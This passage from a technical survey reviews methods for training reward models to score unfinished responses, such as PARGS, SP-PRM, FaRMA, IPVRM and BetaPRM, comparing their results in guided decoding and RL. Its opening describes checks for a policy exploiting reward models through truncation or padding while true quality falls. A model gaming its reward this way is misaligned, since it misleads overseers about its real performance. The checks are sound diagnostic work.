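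A more informative check is to rescore truncated responses after completing them. The developer takes a few hundred, lets the same version of the policy continue them under a much higher token limit, and scores them again at the EOS token. If they averaged 2.4 when cut off and 1.3 once complete, truncation raised their average score by 1.1 points. Repeating the check at several points in training helps explain the gap. A gap that exists from the start reflects how the reward model treats fragments, while a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit that treatment. The developer also counts responses that still don't end separately, because leaving them out could hide the worst cases.

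A developer using dense rewards can run the padding tests by Gao and colleagues before training starts. The developer edits good responses by appending nonsense, repeating a step or splitting one step into several, then computes the total reward under the planned reward rule. If any of these edits raises the total, a policy could learn to make it. During training, the developer can plot the number of steps and the total process reward beside a measure of quality that doesn't use the same reward model, such as an answer checker or human ratings. In the failures described above, the process reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

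## Can a reward model be trained to score unfinished responses?

The obvious remedy for unreliable prefix scores is to train the reward model on prefixes. The difficulty is finding labels, because people find fragments hard to compare. Rashid and colleagues (2024) asked two people to pick the more promising of two summaries, some complete and some cut at a quarter, half or three-quarters of their length. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 43% to 50% of the cut ones. (There were about ten pairs at each length, so these figures are rough.)

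Instead of collecting new judgements, most researchers derive a target for each prefix from what they already know about complete responses.

### Passing the label down to the prefix

Rashid and colleagues call their method PARGS. It cuts both responses in a pair after the same number of tokens, i, and assumes that the opening of the better response is also the better opening. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the openings:

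loss(i) = −log sigmoid(r(x, first i tokens of chosen) − r(x, first i tokens of rejected)).

In principle there is one such loss for every length, but training uses a random sample of truncations, 1.5 to 2 times as many as there are full pairs.

If both responses open with "Put the egg in boiling water and", the two inputs are identical, their scores cancel, and training learns nothing from that cut. An opening can also appear in many pairs and win some of them. The labels then push its score both ways, and it settles at a level that reflects how often responses with that opening win. Lemma 2 in the paper states this exactly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

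sigmoid(r(x, prefix 1) − r(x, prefix 2)) = the probability that a response starting with prefix 1 beats one starting with prefix 2.

If responses that start by boiling the egg beat, seven times in ten, responses that start by microwaving it, the scores of the two openings differ by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Such a score predicts how good the response will be if the dataset's writers finish it.

Even a flexible model isn't guaranteed to achieve this result, because a single score per prefix can't reproduce every pattern of wins. Suppose prefix A always leads to a response scoring 0, prefix B leads to 5 or −5 with equal probability, and prefix C always leads to 1. A and B each beat the other half the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. Scores that match those two win rates would also predict that C beats B 73% of the time, but the true figure is 51%, so training can only find scores that approximate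 the three rates.

The loss also does little to constrain how scores at one length compare with scores at another. Adding 3 to the score of every 20-token prefix would change the loss only for pairs in which one response is shorter than 20 tokens. Such a shift is harmless when comparing candidates of equal length, but it matters if training rewards the policy for changes in the score.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined how much the label of a whole response reveals about its opening. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on only the opening part of each response, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of complete responses.

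| Share of each response kept | Accuracy, Skywork data | Accuracy, RLHFlow data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85% | 65.96% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |
| 33% | – | 62.44% |
| 25% | 69.92% | – |

So the first half of a response usually contains enough information to learn what people prefer, which makes using inherited labels less risky than it seems. The differences in the Skywork column down to 40% are too small to suggest that shorter training data is better.

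The experiment tested these models on complete responses, so it doesn't show that they score fragments well. The cuts were also proportional, so half of a 400-token response was still twice as long as half of a 200-token one, and a model could still learn to prefer length. A model can also have a good average on a benchmark while missing every response that goes wrong in its last paragraph. Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve metrics while moving further from human values.

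### Predicting the final score

A reward model can also learn from each complete text on its own, without pairs. Deng and Raffel took this approach in 2023 with reward-augmented decoding, which steers a language model away from toxic text or towards a chosen sentiment. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, describe the training. Each text of T tokens has a label y between 0 and 1, and every prefix of the text gets that label as its target:

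loss(t) = λ(t) × (r(first t tokens) − y)², where λ(t) = t / (1 + 2 + … + T).

The weight λ(t) is proportional to the length of the prefix, so in a 100-token text the last prefix counts 100 times as much as the first. This makes sense because a late prefix is nearly the whole text.

If several texts share a prefix, the loss is lowest when the prefix's score is the weighted average of the texts' labels. This average gives more weight to the labels of shorter texts, because the same prefix makes up a larger part of a shorter text. For example, if a 10-token prefix appears in a 20-token text with label 1 and a 40-token text with label 0, the plain average is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.80.

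Controlled decoding, introduced by Mudgal and colleagues, also uses a squared loss but gets its target by sampling. The base language model finishes the prefix, an ordinary reward model scores the finished response, and the prefix scorer is trained to predict that score. The target is a direct estimate of the expected final score under the base model. Rashid and colleagues point out that a new base model requires new continuations and new training.

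Most long prefixes occur only once in the datasets, as Troshin and colleagues note, so each target is the label of one response rather than an average over several. Methods that learn from existing text therefore rely on the network to give similar prefixes similar scores.

### Filtering the inherited labels

Xie and colleagues try to remove the inherited labels that are wrong for the fragment. Their method, SP-PRM, works as follows:

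1. Cut each pair of responses at a few random positions.
2. Score both openings with a reference reward model, trained on complete responses.
3. Discard the pair of openings if the reference model prefers the opening of the worse response.
4. Weight the remaining pairs by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's predicted preference, and train with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Entropy is highest when the two scores are equal and falls as they move apart, so pairs with more confident predictions get more weight. A pair with a 3-point gap gets 3.6 times the weight of a pair with equal scores, and a pair with a 5-point gap gets 17 times the weight, which means a few pairs with large gaps could dominate the training.

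This method is somewhat circular because its filter depends on prefix scores from a model that wasn't trained to score prefixes, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. To justify the filter, Xie and colleagues cite the reward models' agreement with language-model judges on which fragment is better. The filter may therefore preserve the reward model's ability to recognize good text without adding much information about how good the finished response will be.

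Training only modestly increased how often the opening of the better response scored higher. The largest retrained model, with about 3 billion parameters, reached 64.7% at 50 tokens, compared with 60% for the ordinary models in the earlier test.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Mathematics offers a cleaner label, because a program can check the final answer. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao and colleagues give every prefix of a solution the outcome of that solution. Their model, IPVRM, scores a prefix in the DPO style, but divides by its length:

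v(t) = (β/t) × (log-probability of the first t tokens under the trained model − the same under the reference model).

Dividing by t stops the score from growing just because the text gets longer. The loss at each prefix is

- −log sigmoid(v(t) − m) if the final answer is correct,
- −log sigmoid(−v(t) − m) if it is wrong,

where the margin m pushes the two groups further apart. An earlier method, Implicit PRM, applies a similar loss only to the total for the whole solution.

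Gao and colleagues keep only problems that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and take one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Half of the training solutions are therefore correct, however hard the problem is, so the score isn't a true probability of success. They describe it as a way to tell good prefixes from bad ones, not as a calibrated forecast.

Training on every prefix helped most with finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the wrong step in a solution, a 0.6-billion-parameter IPVRM reached an F1 score of 39.1, compared with 25.4 for Implicit PRM. The gap was smaller at 8 billion parameters, 45.6 against 42.2. At choosing the best of several complete solutions, the 8-billion-parameter models were practically tied, at 46.8% and 46.7%.

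The best weighting of the prefixes depended on the task. Giving more weight to late prefixes improved the choice among complete solutions, while favoring early ones improved error detection.

A model can also learn how far to trust its own score. The usual label, K correct answers out of 16 sampled continuations, is noisy. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li and colleagues have the model predict a whole distribution for the chance of success, a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ. Its standard deviation is

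σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.7, a concentration of 20 gives a standard deviation of 0.10, and a concentration of 2 gives 0.26. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the observed count K under this distribution, so it is much higher for a confident prediction in the wrong place than for a vague one. An additional term penalizes high concentration when μ is far from K/16.

Li and colleagues tested this model, BetaPRM, on mathematics problems with images. When choosing among 16 complete solutions, it picked a correct one 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points more often than a standard process reward model, averaged over four benchmarks. Part of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also subtracts a penalty for uncertain steps. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard model.

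They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling and which prefix to continue from. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens, with slightly higher accuracy. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 15.33% to 16.67%, which looks like two more problems out of 150, so the token reduction is better established than the accuracy gain. When they replaced the learned uncertainty with √(μ(1 − μ)), computed from a standard model's score, accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks.

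### Results in guided decoding

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with ARGS, a method that guides decoding with a reward model trained only on full responses. Both methods score the ten most likely next tokens at each step. A separate full-response reward model scored the finished texts. The table shows that model's average score for the first three tasks and, for translation, BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

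| Task | No guidance | ARGS | PARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | −0.11 ± 0.28 | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 2.36 ± 0.20 |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | −0.88 ± 0.19 |
| General prompts (UltraFeedback) | −0.18 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| English–German translation | 31.7 ± 3.6 | 29.4 ± 3.4 | 33.2 ± 3.5 |

The gain on summaries is clear, and GPT-4 preferred PARGS's summaries to those of ARGS in 73% of comparisons. Some of the gain comes from decoding, since ARGS always takes the top-scoring token and PARGS samples. When PARGS also took the top token, its reward was 2.06. The gain is barely significant on general prompts (p = 0.04), and there is no sign of one on dialogue (p = 0.46). In translation, where PARGS took the top token, the statistical errors are about as large as the differences. The results are consistent with the idea that a reward model trained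 on full responses can do harm when it guides every token, but they can't establish it.

The amount of prefix data mattered. With only as many cut pairs as full pairs, PARGS scored 1.64 on summaries, hardly better than ARGS. Guidance strength mattered even more. In a separate test on summaries, the reward rose from −0.02 with weak guidance to 3.88 with strong guidance. The figures from this test and the main experiment don't seem to be comparable, though, because the settings listed for the main experiment gave a reward of 3.88 in this test but 2.36 in the main experiment.

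A later test by the same group was much less favourable. With a newer 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Rashid and colleagues (2025) report rewards on summaries of 1.56 ± 0.19 for PARGS and 1.46 ± 0.16 for ARGS, a difference well within the error. Controlled decoding scored 1.15 ± 0.16, and the model without guidance scored 0.98 ± 0.18.

SP-PRM provides another check on inherited labels, because Xie and colleagues also trained a version without the reference model, using the same kind of loss as PARGS. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the guided response at least as good as an unguided one, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF.

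| How the reward model guides the output | Ordinary reward model | Inherited labels only | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (ARGS) | 56.3% | 46.0% | 57.0% |
| Every chunk of tokens | 68.0% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| At points of high uncertainty | 62.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Best of 16 complete responses | 69.0% | 64.3% | 67.0% |
| Best of 64 complete responses | 71.7% | 67.0% | 77.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 300 prompts, which would give each a standard error of just under 3 points, so most single comparisons are inconclusive. The pattern for inherited labels is clear, though. Across two language models and six search methods, reward models trained on these labels did worse than the ordinary reward model in 11 of 12 cases. Xie and colleagues show one of the resulting texts, a recipe for scrambled eggs that breaks down into "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

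This contradicts PARGS less than it seems to, because both tests used HH-RLHF, where PARGS's own gain was not significant. Neither paper tests the possibility, but inherited labels may work better for short summaries, where the opening commits the writer to one interpretation of the post, than for dialogue, where many good and bad answers begin alike.

Xie and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.6% to 10.3% for SP-PRM in GPT-4's evaluations. They also claim a 15% to 25% rise in average reward on HH-RLHF, but their results table shows a rise of only 1% to 10% over the same search method without SP-PRM when SP-PRM guides the search on unfinished text. When SP-PRM chose among complete responses, the average reward fell in all four cases, for example from 3.26 to 3.04 with 64 candidates, though GPT-4's rating rose in three of them.

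One likely explanation is that the model measuring the reward resembles the ordinary reward model, so choosing the response that the ordinary model scores highest raises the measured reward, whether or not the response is better. Another is that training a reward model on fragments made it slightly worse at judging whole responses. The reward didn't fall on summaries or mathematics.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, guiding every token with an ordinary reward model cut a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5%. With SP-PRM, accuracy was 52.5%, still below the unguided score. Guiding chunks instead of single tokens raised accuracy to 57.5% with the ordinary reward model and 61.0% with SP-PRM. How often the reward model guides generation seems to matter at least as much as how it was trained to score prefixes.

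### The case for scoring the best continuation

Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue that PARGS and controlled decoding both have the wrong objective. Their example against PARGS has four responses to one prompt. The best response and two poor ones share an opening, and a mediocre response opens differently. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best response beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the poor ones. The shared opening has won one comparison in three, so by Lemma 2 its score is log(1/2), or −0.69, relative to the other opening. A program that follows these scores rejects the only opening that leads to the best response.

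Controlled decoding can make the same mistake, as in the earlier example of an opening that leads equally often to scores of 6 or −6. This matters because guided decoding keeps steering after the current token, so the response should turn out better than the base model's average.

Their remedy, FaRMA, trains each prefix to match its best extension. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on full responses and

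loss = ½ × (V(prefix) − max V(prefix + next token))²,

where the maximum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If this loss reaches zero everywhere, the score of the best complete response passes back, one token at a time, to each of its prefixes. Rashid and colleagues prove that in this ideal case no prefix can outscore one that leads to the best response.

Using the maximum is error-prone in practice because most tokens in the vocabulary never follow a given prefix in the data. Their scores are therefore guesses, and the maximum selects the highest one. If the model overestimates the score of one unusual token, the error can raise the score of every prefix before it. The Bradley-Terry loss on full responses limits such errors only indirectly.

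An ordinary reward model would need a separate run for every token in the vocabulary to compute this maximum. FaRMA's network scores every possible next token in one run, so decoding also takes much less compute. FaRMA used about 53 reward-model calls per summary, compared with 584 for PARGS, and wrote 100 summaries in 5 minutes instead of 31. Troshin and colleagues made a similar change to reward-augmented decoding, and their version controlled toxicity and sentiment about as well as the slower original.

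FaRMA's reward on summaries was 2.05 ± 0.15, about two standard errors above PARGS and level with PPO. On dialogue, FaRMA scored 1.80 ± 0.18, not clearly different from PARGS at 1.63 ± 0.17. Cascade reward sampling, which uses an ordinary reward model, had the highest dialogue score among the methods that leave the language model unchanged, at 1.92 ± 0.19. FaRMA changes both the network and the target, so these results don't show how much the new target contributes.

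### Steering a frozen model and training a policy

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that stay fixed while the reward model steers or selects their output.

| Method | Target for a prefix | Tested as a reward in RL? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARGS | Label of the whole response | No | Summaries, dialogue, general prompts, translation |
| Reward-augmented decoding | Label of the whole text | No | Toxicity, sentiment |
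| Controlled decoding | Average score of the base model's continuations | No | Summaries, dialogue, general prompts |
| SP-PRM | Label of the whole response, filtered | No | Dialogue, harmful requests, summaries, mathematics |
| FaRMA | Score of the best continuation | No | Summaries, dialogue, general prompts |
| BetaPRM | Successes in 16 continuations | No | Mathematics with images |
| IPVRM | Right or wrong final answer | Yes | Mathematics |

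(For the two methods of other groups, the tasks are those in the papers discussed here.)

Steering decoding is an easier test of a reward model than RL. In decoding, the reward model only has to rank a handful of candidates to which a fixed language model already assigns high probability. In RL, errors that rarely affect a choice among ten tokens can become the main thing a policy learns.

Gao and colleagues used IPVRM in RL by combining its scores with a check of the final answer. They measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

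| Policy | Checker only | With a DPO reward model | With IPVRM | With IPVRM and DistRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 14.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 33.5% | 34.3% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

DistRL extends the policy update to likely tokens that the policy didn't sample, adjusting their probabilities using the change in score that each would bring. IPVRM raised accuracy for all four policies, although the gains for the Llama models were small, while the DPO reward model lowered it for two. The checker was part of the reward throughout, so the policy could not do well by raising IPVRM's score alone.

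The scores for individual tokens were still poor forecasts. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens in partial solutions and let the policy finish the solution once from each. The value of the prefix predicted success moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.64, but the change in value from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome. Some of this weakness was to be expected, because one token rarely decides whether a solution succeeds and a single continuation is a noisy measure. Gao and colleagues conclude that these changes in value are useful as a local push towards text the reward model favours, not as estimates of long-term reward.

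IPVRM also had to keep learning as the policy changed. In a test with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, simply retraining on each new batch reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The batches were unbalanced because easy problems produce mostly correct solutions and hard problems mostly wrong ones. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome for each problem and adjusting the score for the problem's difficulty kept training stable.
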